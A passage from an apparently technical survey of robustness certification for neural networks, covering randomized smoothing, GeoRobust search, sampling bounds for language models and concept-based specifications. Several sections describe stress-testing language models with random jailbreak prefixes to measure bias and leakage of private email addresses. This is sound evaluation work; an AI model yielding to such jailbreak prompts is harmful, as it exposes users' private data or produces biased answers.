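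The formula works because brightness shifts add up. Brightening the picture by 0.05 and then adding a random e is the same as adding 0.05 + e to the original. The vote on the brightened picture therefore uses the same bell curve of shifts, centred on 0.05 instead of 0. In the worst case, the network answers A for every total shift below 0.128, which covers 90% of the original curve, and gives another label above that. Moving the centre to 0.05 leaves 78% of the curve below 0.128, and moving it to 0.128 leaves exactly half, so A loses its majority. No other network with the same pA can lose that majority at a smaller shift.

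Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this formula for random noise added to each pixel, which gives a certificate covering all images within a certain pixel distance of the input. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended it to transformation parameters such as angles and distances.

*Position* (2025) emphasises that the certificate applies to the *smoothed classifier*, which is the whole voting procedure. The original network may still fail at a brightness shift of 0.03, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the vote on every input. If no label has a clear majority, the procedure gives no answer.

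The guarantee also has a stated probability of error, α, because the count in step 3 may be unrepresentative. Reducing this uncertainty takes many copies. Even if all n copies receive label A, pA cannot exceed α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ, and 100,000 copies at most 3.8σ.

A larger σ also allows a larger radius, but the network then has to classify more heavily altered copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly for this reason, and that training the network on noisy inputs helps. Certification uses only the network's outputs, but good results usually require retraining the network.

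### Why rotation does not fit the formula

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) calls a change *resolvable* if applying it twice is the same as applying it once at some other setting. Brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and shifts by whole pixels are resolvable, and so is a combination of the four. Brightness is resolvable only if the program lets pixel values go above white or below black. Real cameras cut values off at those limits, which the TSS certificates for brightness do not model.

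Rotation is not resolvable, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees blends them twice, so the result differs slightly from rotating it once by 30 degrees. The random copies of a rotated picture therefore differ from those the theorem assumes.

Ignoring this difference still gives a useful defence, though not a certificate. Fischer and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with the worst of 100 random rotations of up to 30 degrees, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. A vote over random rotations raised accuracy under the attack to 85%, without retraining.

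### Two ways to bound the interpolation error

Fischer and colleagues get a certificate by smoothing twice. Let E be an upper bound on the pixel distance between a picture rotated twice and the same picture rotated once by the sum of the angles. They first use random pixel noise to build an inner classifier whose label cannot change within a distance of E, so it gives both rotated pictures the same label. They then take a vote of the inner classifier over random angles, and the formula gives a radius in degrees.

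The limit E has to hold for every rotation an attacker might choose and for nearly all the random angles in the vote. If it may fail for a share ρ of the random angles, the method subtracts ρ from pA and adds it to pB before computing the radius. On small pictures, interval bounds covered every possible attack angle. Computing them took too long on ImageNet, so the ImageNet experiments used the largest error found at ten random angles. The ImageNet certificates therefore hold against randomly chosen rotations but not against the worst one.

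Two layers of sampling take a lot of computation. A typical ImageNet certificate used 50 random angles with 2,500 noisy copies at each, which required 125,000 runs of the network and took about 100 seconds.

Fischer and colleagues also identify a problem with using rotation certificates in a deployed system, which may receive a picture that someone has already rotated. With pixel noise, a certificate around the received picture also covers the original, because distance is the same in both directions. But rotating a picture back does not recover the original exactly, so a rotation certificate around the received picture may not cover the original. Most methods therefore certify unrotated test pictures and assume that similar pictures will behave the same way. Fischer and colleagues instead estimated an E that should hold for at least 99% of MNIST digits, and used it to certify that 91 of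 100 maliciously rotated digits had the same label as their unseen originals.

TSS uses a fixed grid of angles instead of random ones. At each grid angle, the program rotates the picture, takes a vote over copies with pixel noise, and computes the radius R, which is now a distance between pictures. If every rotation in the range produces a picture within R of some grid picture, the certificate covers the whole range.

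Smoothing gives the voting procedure the Lipschitz constant required for a grid test, regardless of the network's depth. The test also requires a bound on how much the image changes between grid angles.

To do this, the program measures the distance at many finer angles and allows for the gaps between them, much as DeepG does. For a CIFAR-10 picture, Li, Rimanic and colleagues used 556 grid angles with 200 finer angles in each interval, which took under two seconds. The network runs only at the grid angles, on up to 10,000 noisy copies at each. The program stops sampling at an angle as soon as R is clearly large enough, and stops processing the picture if any angle fails.

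For example, R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. The certificate succeeds if no rotated picture is more than 0.6 from the nearest grid picture. For comparison, turning a single grey-scale pixel from black to white moves a picture a distance of 1.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

TSS gave the first substantial certificates against worst-case semantic changes on the full ImageNet dataset. The table shows results published in 2021 for 500 test images from each dataset, with an error probability of 0.1%. TSS used 100,000 copies of each image for brightness, contrast, blur and shifts. Ordinary accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unchanged images.

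| Change | Images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 50° | MNIST | 99.4% | 97.4% | 20 |
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 83.2% | 70.6% | 53 |
| Rotation up to 30° | CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 63.6% | 141 |
| Rotation up to 30° | ImageNet | 46.2% | 30.4% | 2,358 |
| Scaling up to 30% | ImageNet | 50.8% | 26.4% | 1,201 |
| Brightness up to 40% | ImageNet | 72.2% | 70.0% | 45 |
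| Brightness and contrast up to 40% | ImageNet | 72.2% | 61.4% | 326 |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 72.6% | 50.0% | 162 |
| Small blur, shift, brightness and contrast together | ImageNet | 61.6% | 32.8% | 238 |

Fischer and colleagues had certified 37% of CIFAR-10 images for 10-degree rotations and 22% for 30-degree rotations. In the TSS comparison, DeepG, the deterministic method, certified 62.5% at 10 degrees and 10.6% at 30 degrees, although the methods did not all use the same network.

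The benefit of smoothing depends heavily on the type of change. An undefended ImageNet classifier was 74.4% accurate on ordinary pictures and got none right under the strongest attack that changed brightness and contrast. The smoothed classifier was about two percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures and had certificates for 61.4% of pictures.

The results for rotation were much less favourable. Smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy by 28 points, and the smoothed classifier was 37.8% accurate under attack, compared with 37.0% for the undefended one. It was therefore barely more robust against these attacks, and its main advantage was that some of its robustness was provable.

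Adjusting the noise does not remove this drawback. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was 55.6% accurate on unrotated ImageNet images, but only 9.8% were certified. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 32.2% and certified accuracy was 20.0%, both lower than at σ = 0.5, the value used for the table.

These calculations can in principle be used on much larger networks, but they may be slow. If a model took one second per input, the 100,000 runs for a single certificate would take about 28 hours, unless several ran at once. Rotation could need far more, since a grid of 556 angles with 10,000 copies at each angle requires about 5.6 million runs. A grid over several settings also grows exponentially with the number of settings, as it does for deterministic proofs.

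### A network in place of the formula

Some changes, such as defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, are not resolvable and have no convenient formula for the error either. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to imitate such a change. One part of the network encodes the setting, another encodes the picture, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the changed picture.

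This makes the change resemble a brightness shift, except that the addition happens in the code instead of the pixels. The resemblance is imperfect, because applying the change a second time means encoding the altered picture again. Hao and colleagues compensate by adding noise to the code as well as to the setting. The radius becomes

radius = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M), where M = max √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

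Here σ₁ is the noise on the setting, σ₂ is the noise on the code, and D measures how far the change departs from simple addition. M takes the largest value over all settings in the range. When D is 0, this is the original formula. If D is 1 and both noise levels are 0.1, the radius in the brightness example falls from 0.128 to 0.091.

The imitation also introduces an error. Hao and colleagues show that if it differs from the real change by less than ε, the true radius is greater than the computed one multiplied by (1 − Aε), where A depends on the imitating network. The certificate therefore depends on the error staying below ε, which, as with learned generators, is hard to guarantee for every picture. M has a similar weakness, because an optimiser that misses the true maximum would give too large a radius.

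With a 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 45.3% of pictures for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. Earlier methods could not certify any of these changes. Hao and colleagues also attacked an ordinary network using three changes, and its accuracy was below GSmooth's certified figure for each, for example 33.1% for rotational blur. For rotation by up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6% of pictures and TSS certified 70.6%, so a formula designed for a specific change still worked better where one existed. Hao and colleagues tested only on the small pictures in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

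### Moving cameras and combined sensors

When a camera moves, nearby objects shift more in the picture than distant ones, so the program needs data on the shape of the scene. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) cites two extensions of smoothing to camera motion by Hu and colleagues. Camera-motion smoothing draws random camera movements, and pixel-wise smoothing adds noise to the pixels, much as TSS does for rotation. Durand and colleagues derive deterministic bounds from a formula that links camera position to pixel values, but they still consider robustness to camera motion an open problem.

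Self-driving systems often combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies the robustness of systems that use both to detect the car in front. It covers rotations of that car, as when it turns, and changes in its distance, as when it brakes suddenly.

The output is a confidence score and a three-dimensional box instead of a label, so COMMIT takes the median output over noisy copies. It adds separate amounts of noise to the image and the point cloud, σx and σp. Let Mx and Mp be the largest distances from any changed image or point cloud to its nearest grid point. The median confidence anywhere in the range is then at least the lowest value, over the grid, of the percentile

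Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

If Mx is 0.3σx and Mp is 0.4σp, the square root is 0.5, which gives the 31st percentile. If at least 69% of the noisy copies at every grid point gave a confidence of 0.8 or more, the median would stay at or above 0.8 throughout the range, apart from sampling error.

COMMIT needs no formula for the change, because a simulator can produce the image and point cloud for each grid setting. But it assumes that the distortion between two nearby settings is never greater than at the settings themselves. Huang, Li and colleagues checked this assumption empirically but did not prove it, so the guarantee is weaker than the stated error probability suggests. In the CARLA driving simulator, their best result for rotation was 100% certified detection, and the best certified result for the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was 53.23%.

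### Noise that follows the data

Recent work has moved towards noise that produces realistic images. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) takes a vote over computer-generated views of a radar target. This improved measured accuracy both with and without an attack, but the reported gains are not certified.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) compute certificates in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. For each picture, their method finds the 500 most similar pictures in a collection and works out the directions in which they vary. It then adds noise only in those directions, with more noise where the variation is greater. On portraits, the noise changes smiles, eyes and skin tone instead of covering the face in speckles. The usual formula applies once the directions are rescaled, and the certified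 region is an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions in which similar pictures differ most.

On a smile-detection test, this method certified 92% of pictures at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel noise. The comparison is uneven because the same σ produces noise of different sizes in the two methods. Both figures come from only 100 pictures, and using only 100 noisy copies of each limited the certified radius to at most 1.5σ. Niazi and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, but reported its accuracy under noise instead of certificates. They caution that the method suits aligned portraits better than ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

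The ellipsoid contains only pictures that differ from the original by an exact mixture of the variations among its neighbours, and a real change of expression would almost always differ slightly from such a mixture. The ellipsoid also does not correspond to a range a person could state, such as "up to 10 degrees of rotation". The guarantee assumes that the noise stays the same when the picture changes. In use, a system given the changed picture would look up that picture's own neighbours and add different noise, so the certificate would not apply to its answer.

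## Searching and sampling large models as black boxes

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote over randomly altered copies of an input, so a user has to run thousands of copies of every input to benefit from it. Black-box testing examines the original network. The tester chooses inputs and reads the outputs without using the parameters, so the approach also works on models whose parameters are private. Some black-box methods search for the semantic change that the network handles worst, and others draw inputs at random and bound how often the network fails.

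### Dividing the range into boxes

GeoRobust, the tool in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scale that gives an image its lowest margin. The allowed combinations form a box with one dimension per setting. GeoRobust applies the combination at the centre of the box, runs the network and records the margin. It then cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides, measures the margin at the new centres and selects which boxes to cut next.

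A box is worth cutting if the margin at its centre is low, or if the box is so large that the margin could fall much lower elsewhere inside it. The right balance between the two depends on how fast the margin can change, which nobody knows in advance. GeoRobust therefore builds on DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993 that, roughly, cuts a box if it could contain the lowest margin under any possible rate of change. GeoRobust cuts more boxes per round than DIRECT, because a graphics processor can run many queries at once in little extra time.

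GeoRobust also estimates how low the margin could go. Suppose the range is −15 to 15 degrees of rotation, and after the first cut the margins are 1.1 at −10 degrees, 2.0 at 0 and 1.6 at 10. The steepest slope between neighbouring points is (2.0 − 1.1) / 10 = 0.09 per degree. The lowest margin is at the centre of the box from −15 to −5 degrees, whose ends are 5 degrees away. GeoRobust estimates the minimum as 1.1 − 0.09 × 5 = 0.65. If the estimate is still positive when the search stops, GeoRobust counts the picture as verified.

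### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

The GeoRobust paper tests 18 ImageNet classifiers on combinations of rotation by up to 20 degrees, scaling by up to 10%, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, a tenth of a 224-pixel image. The table shows seven of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | "Verified" | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
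| Large BEiT | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 10.5 |
| BEiT | 65 million | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 4.9 |
| Large ViT | 300 million | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 10.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 4.8 |
| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 5.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 3.1 |

These networks are far larger than any in the deterministic proofs for rotation. The developers report that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, but there are large exceptions. Swin did worse than ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters, and the smaller BEiT did better than the large ViT.

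### What "verified" means in these results

The estimate of 0.65 in the example would be proven if the margin could never change by more than 0.09 per degree and GeoRobust applied this limit to every box. However, 0.09 is only the steepest slope between the points it queried. The margin can change faster at some places between two points than the average slope between them, so measured slopes can underestimate the true limit but never overestimate it.

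GeoRobust also applies the slope only to the box with the lowest margin at its centre. In the example, the margin could drop from 1.6 at 10 degrees to below zero at 13 degrees, and the estimate would still be 0.65. The developers state that the estimate is a valid lower bound if the chosen box contains the true minimum. The search cannot confirm that it does, and even if it does, the estimate is valid only if the measured slope is steep enough.

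GeoRobust does have a convergence theorem. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the margin when each setting's range is rescaled to length 1. After T rounds with n settings, the lowest margin found is above the true minimum by less than

K / (T + 1)^(1/n).

The ImageNet benchmark allowed at most 150 rounds with four settings, so the theorem permits a gap of up to 0.29K. To turn this into a proof, one would need a value for K, and the developers did not establish one for these networks. (Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is itself an NP-hard problem.)

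Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the share of robust images, but the "verified" figure is an estimate that could be above or below the true share. For Swin, the 21-point gap between the two figures probably consists of images where the search found no failure but the measured slopes were steep enough to make their estimates negative.

The comparison with earlier methods is misleading for the same reason. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, GeoRobust "verified" 74.8% of images and TSS certified 70.6%. The TSS figure has a 0.1% error probability for each image, while GeoRobust's has no bound on its error. GeoRobust's results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were identical to those of a grid search in all five tests, so its lower-bound estimate excluded no image that had passed the grid search.

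### The cost of adding settings

With n settings and at most D rounds of cutting along each side, GeoRobust makes up to 3^(nD) queries, as many as a full grid. For one setting and D = 5, the maximum is 243 queries. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests varied one setting at a time and averaged 244 queries, so GeoRobust was in effect running the whole grid.

Four settings at the same depth would need up to 3²⁰ queries, or about 3.5 billion. In a separate test, GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds to make about 1,300 queries to a ResNet-50. At that speed, 3.5 billion queries would take about 140 days for one image.

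The benchmark used D = 6, which gives a limit of 282 billion queries, but stopped after at most 3,000, or about one hundred-millionth of the grid. The short times in the table therefore depend on searching only this small fraction.

Network size matters much less. A small-patch ViT with 86 million parameters needed 1,471 queries on average, and the large ViT with 300 million needed 1,410. The larger network took about twice as long because each query took longer.

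The search is still a good way to find failures. On the ResNet-50 with all four settings, GeoRobust gave the same figure, 46%, as a grid of 100,000 queries, and took 4.5 seconds instead of 251.

### What random samples can show

This kind of search does not carry over easily to language models, because a few numeric ranges cannot describe the possible wordings of a prompt. Researchers instead write a program that generates random prompts, run the model on n independent draws, and have a judge mark each answer as a pass or a failure. They use the results to bound the probability that the model fails on a prompt from this program.

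The calculation is the same as for the 1,000 random angles in the first section. If none of 1,000 answers fails, the failure rate p is at most about 0.3% at 95% confidence, because (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ is below 5% for any higher rate. The calculation does not involve the model's size or design.

When some answers fail, the failure rate is usually bounded above and below with the *Clopper–Pearson interval*. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as many. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper limit for zero failures in n samples as 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 1,000 samples this is 0.37%, slightly higher than the earlier figure because the interval splits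 the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

We cannot learn anything about the worst prompt from this result. The 20-word sentence in the earlier example had 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions. If the model failed on 0.3% of them, there would be about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ failing versions, and an attacker needs only one. Reducing the bound to 0.003% would take about 100,000 samples without a failure, and no number of random samples can reduce it to zero.

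An *average-case* guarantee limits how often a model fails on inputs from a stated distribution, while a *worst-case* guarantee covers every input in the set. Suppose a classifier fails on a picture only within a band 0.04 degrees wide in a 40-degree range of rotation. A worst-case proof over that range is impossible because the classifier fails at some angles. Its failure rate on uniformly random angles is 0.1%, and a test of 1,000 such angles would miss the band entirely 37% of the time. Random sampling can also support a worst-case guarantee, as in TSS, whose certificates cover every angle because smoothing limits how fast the vote can change with the angle.

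The guarantee needed depends on how inputs arise. If vibration tilts a camera at random, a failure rate of 0.1% may be what an engineer wants to know. But if someone bolts the camera in place at an angle that causes failures, the network could fail on the same scene every time.

### Changing the person in the prompt

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, argue that worst-case certification is uninformative for language models because attacks can always find a prompt that produces a biased answer. A yes-or-no certificate would therefore always come out as no, while a failure rate can at least distinguish between models. This argument is convincing for the set of all possible prompts, but less so for a narrow set, such as versions of one sentence with a few words replaced by synonyms, where a model could be right every time.

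The specifications start from prompts that are identical except for the gender or race of the person they mention. A program adds the same random prefix to each prompt, the model answers, and an automatic detector checks the answers for bias. The certificate bounds the probability that the answers are unbiased when the program draws a new prefix.

The simplest program draws a string of random tokens. Another starts with a well-known *jailbreak*, a text written to make a model ignore its safety training. It randomly inserts instructions from other jailbreaks and occasionally replaces a token with a random one. For models with public parameters, a third program adds random noise to the jailbreak's embeddings.

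Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models at 95% confidence, using 50 random prefixes for each certificate. The table shows results for six of them, averaged over 250 sets of prompts about people's professions.

| Model | Unbiased with the unmodified jailbreak | Bounds, random tokens | Bounds, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
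| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.7% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |

Sampling variations of a prompt can be more informative than testing one fixed prompt. In the GPT-4 row, the original jailbreak almost never produced bias, but random modifications of it did so often enough to lower the upper bound to 0.96.

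The highest scores are less informative because, with 50 samples, the lower bound cannot exceed 0.93 even if every answer passes. A model that fails once in 100 draws on average could easily get the same result as one that never fails. Raising the lower bound to 0.999 would require about 3,700 samples with no failures.

The judge introduces another error, which the confidence level does not cover. The detector used for the profession prompts agreed with human judgements of bias in 76% of cases, so the certificate bounds how often the detector finds no bias, which may differ considerably from how often a person would find none. Refusals also count as unbiased, and they accounted for many of the passes by Claude, Llama and GPT-4.

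### Adding distracting text

Adding irrelevant text to a question or reordering its background information should not change the answer. In *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) measured how such changes affect accuracy. They generated prompts from *knowledge graphs*, databases that link entities by named relations.

The program picks a random chain of linked entities and turns it into a multiple-choice question that takes several steps to answer. It randomly chooses which of an entity's names to use and includes a passage about each entity in the chain. In the harder version, it also shuffles the passages and adds others about related but irrelevant entities. Each certificate used 250 prompts, had a confidence level of 95%, and took 10 to 20 minutes. The table gives average bounds on the probability of a correct answer.

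| Model | General knowledge, plain | General knowledge, with distractors | Medicine, plain | Medicine, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

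On general knowledge, the ranges with and without distractors do not overlap for the four larger models, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. These figures compare two average accuracies, so they do not measure robustness over a perturbation set. If accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, the distractors might have changed 15% of answers from right to wrong, or 20% from right to wrong and 5% the other way. Measuring these changes directly would require asking each question with and without distractors and comparing the answers.

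### Rain in front of a vision-language model

A sampling certificate can also cover changes in weather if a simulator can draw the scenes. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced a programming language for writing prompt distributions. They used it to test LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, two vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each, which answer questions about pictures. The program drew 200 random road scenes for each question and type of weather. The table shows 95% bounds on the probability of a correct answer.

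| Question | Model | Clear noon | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

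The fall in Qwen2-VL's score for right turns is far too large to be due to chance, but how to interpret it depends on the specification, which counted only yes as correct because the turn was always clear. In one failure, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. Chaudhary and colleagues call this more cautious than necessary, but a driving instructor might accept it. Both models also did better in the rain on the question about stopping, which would fit a general shift towards caution.

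These certificates cover models with thousands of times as many parameters as most of the networks in deterministic proofs. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that methods based on a network's internals cannot certify such models, because their bounds become too loose on large models and companies do not release the parameters of many leading ones. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to whole conversations, using random paths through a graph of related questions.

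### Random prompts and random answers

A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and testing one answer per prompt can miss rare bad ones. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore combined *Lumos* with *BEAVER*, which bounds the probability that the answer to one fixed prompt follows a rule. They drew 50 random jailbreak prefixes for each of ten requests for a private email address, ran *BEAVER* on every prompt, and used a statistical bound to extend the results to the whole distribution of prompts.

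For Qwen3 4B, the average bounds on the probability of keeping the address private were 0.52 and 0.76. Drawing a single answer per prompt instead gave bounds of 0.94 and 0.99. For the first bounds, *BEAVER* counted every answer the model could give, while the single answers came from the model's default settings, which can make unlikely tokens rarer or exclude them. A certificate therefore has to state how the model chooses its tokens as well as how the prompts arise.

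Nazeri and colleagues instead prove that a failure is possible when random sampling finds none. For one fixed prompt, they search the tree of possible answers, steering towards tokens that the model's internal features associate with harmful text. As with *BEAVER*, adding up the probabilities of the answers found gives a guaranteed bound. Here it is a lower bound on the chance of harm, and it holds however well the steering works. This can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but a low bound does not prove that it is safe. Unlike simple sampling, the search requires access to the model's internals.

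### Certifying every pixel's label at once

A *segmentation network* labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, pedestrian or sky. Certifying each pixel separately is impractical because the certificates' error probabilities add up. A 500 × 500 picture has 250,000 pixels, so keeping the total below 5% would require a probability below 0.00002% for each pixel.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* by using *conformal inference*, which reduces each random test to a single number. The program scores m randomly changed pictures, using a measure such as the largest deviation of any output from a reference value, and takes one of the highest scores as a threshold. If the threshold is the largest of 1,000 scores, then with 95% confidence, a new random picture's score has at most a 0.3% chance of exceeding it.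 The arithmetic is the same as for no failures in 1,000 samples, but one threshold now limits all the outputs together.

The threshold gives a range for every class score at every pixel. This is called *probabilistic reachability* because the ranges contain the network's outputs for most random inputs, whereas deterministic reachability covers all of them. The program marks a pixel as robust if the range for its original class lies entirely above the ranges for all other classes. It marks the pixel as non-robust if another class is always highest, and as unknown if the ranges overlap.

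With so many outputs, simple ranges are often too wide to prove much about robustness. An earlier method trained a small ReLU network to approximate the large one, computed deterministic bounds for the small network, and used conformal inference only for the difference between the two. The small network was often inaccurate, and the deterministic step ran out of time or memory when too many pixels could change. Hashemi and colleagues replaced the small network with a "clipping block" at the end of the original network. They sample outputs and build a convex hull around them. The clipping block keeps outputs inside this hull, so conformal inference has to account only for the usually small differences between the clipped and original outputs.

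Hashemi and colleagues report less conservative results than earlier methods on road scenes and medical images. The guarantee is still average-case, because it depends on the distribution the program draws changes from. A pixel marked as robust could have a different label in the small share of changed images that exceed the threshold, and an attacker who can choose the change might find one.

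## Specifications written in human concepts

The methods described so far require someone to supply the input change as a formula, a trained generator, a list of substitutes or a program that draws random inputs. Some questions do not fit this pattern, such as whether a network labels pictures "truck" because of the wheels or because of something irrelevant. Another approach is to find how the network represents wheels internally and write the specification in terms of that representation.

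### Concept directions

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in space. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to find the direction in this space that corresponds to a concept such as "striped":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
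2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which separates the two sets with a flat boundary.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side. This is the *concept direction*, v, scaled to length 1.

The program measures how much stripes matter to the label "zebra" by calculating how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move along v. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second, its sensitivity to stripes is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra pictures for which this sensitivity is positive.

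The score is a measurement rather than a proof, because it uses the slope at each tested picture, and that slope does not limit how the network's output changes after a larger step or on other pictures. But the method turns a word into a vector, which a verifier can use in a specification.

### Taking concepts from captions

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, instead of collecting example pictures. CLIP converts pictures and text into embeddings in the same space, and is trained so that the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Averaging the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" therefore gives a direction for "metallic". The strength of a concept in a picture is the cosine of the angle between the picture's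 embedding and the concept's direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Their specification language has two basic statements: that the network predicts a certain class, and that one concept is stronger than another. Users can combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". One example is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

This specification requires that whenever the network predicts "truck", its representation of the picture is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Mangal and colleagues describe this as predicting a truck for the right reasons. The specification does not require the label to stay the same, so it is not a robustness specification.

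The network under test has its own embedding space, so the program has to align it with CLIP's. If w is the network's embedding of a picture, the program fits a matrix M and a vector d that bring Mw + d as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same picture. In the main experiment, this map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of test pictures.

The map also makes the specification easy to check. Let z = Mw + d, and let q₁ and q₂ be the directions for wheels and ears, scaled to length 1. Wheels are stronger when

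(z · q₁) / ‖z‖ > (z · q₂) / ‖z‖.

The length ‖z‖ cancels, leaving z · (q₁ − q₂) > 0, which is linear in w. If the network's last layer is also linear, an ordinary solver can search the chosen region for an embedding that is labeled "truck" but scores at least as high for ears as for wheels. If none exists, the specification is proved for that region.

### What the solver checked

Mangal and colleagues tested a ResNet18 classifier on RIVAL10, a collection of ImageNet pictures in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. The classifier was 96.7% accurate. The solver analysed only its last layer, which turns 512 numbers into ten scores and has 5,130 of the network's about 11 million parameters. Each check took at most a few seconds.

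The solver also needs a region of embeddings to search. Most possible embeddings do not correspond to any meaningful picture, so Mangal and colleagues limited the search to a box around the embeddings of pictures that the network labelled "truck". For each of the 512 numbers in an embedding, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value found among those pictures.

Such a box has the same weakness as the boxes around word embeddings, because it contains points that may not correspond to any picture. One of these points can violate the specification even if every real truck picture satisfies it.

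Mangal and colleagues found that the specifications held "only in small regions" and that many violations came from noise in the box. Using only correctly classified pictures made the violations smaller, and dividing the truck pictures among 11 smaller boxes reduced them further. Two of the boxes satisfied every specification, but each contained only a single embedding, so those proofs showed no more than testing one picture would.

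Mangal and colleagues argue from their results that proofs can succeed on very large models, such as ResNet and CLIP. This is true for statements about the last layer. Extending such a proof to every foggy version of a photograph would require showing that the embeddings of all those versions lie inside the box. That means computing bounds through the layers that contain the other 11 million parameters, the step that limits the methods in earlier sections.

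### Proving which pixels an answer depends on

A *formal explanation* is a set of input features that provably determines the network's answer. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes such explanations for images. If the pixels in the explanation stay the same, changing each of the other pixels by up to ε cannot change the answer.

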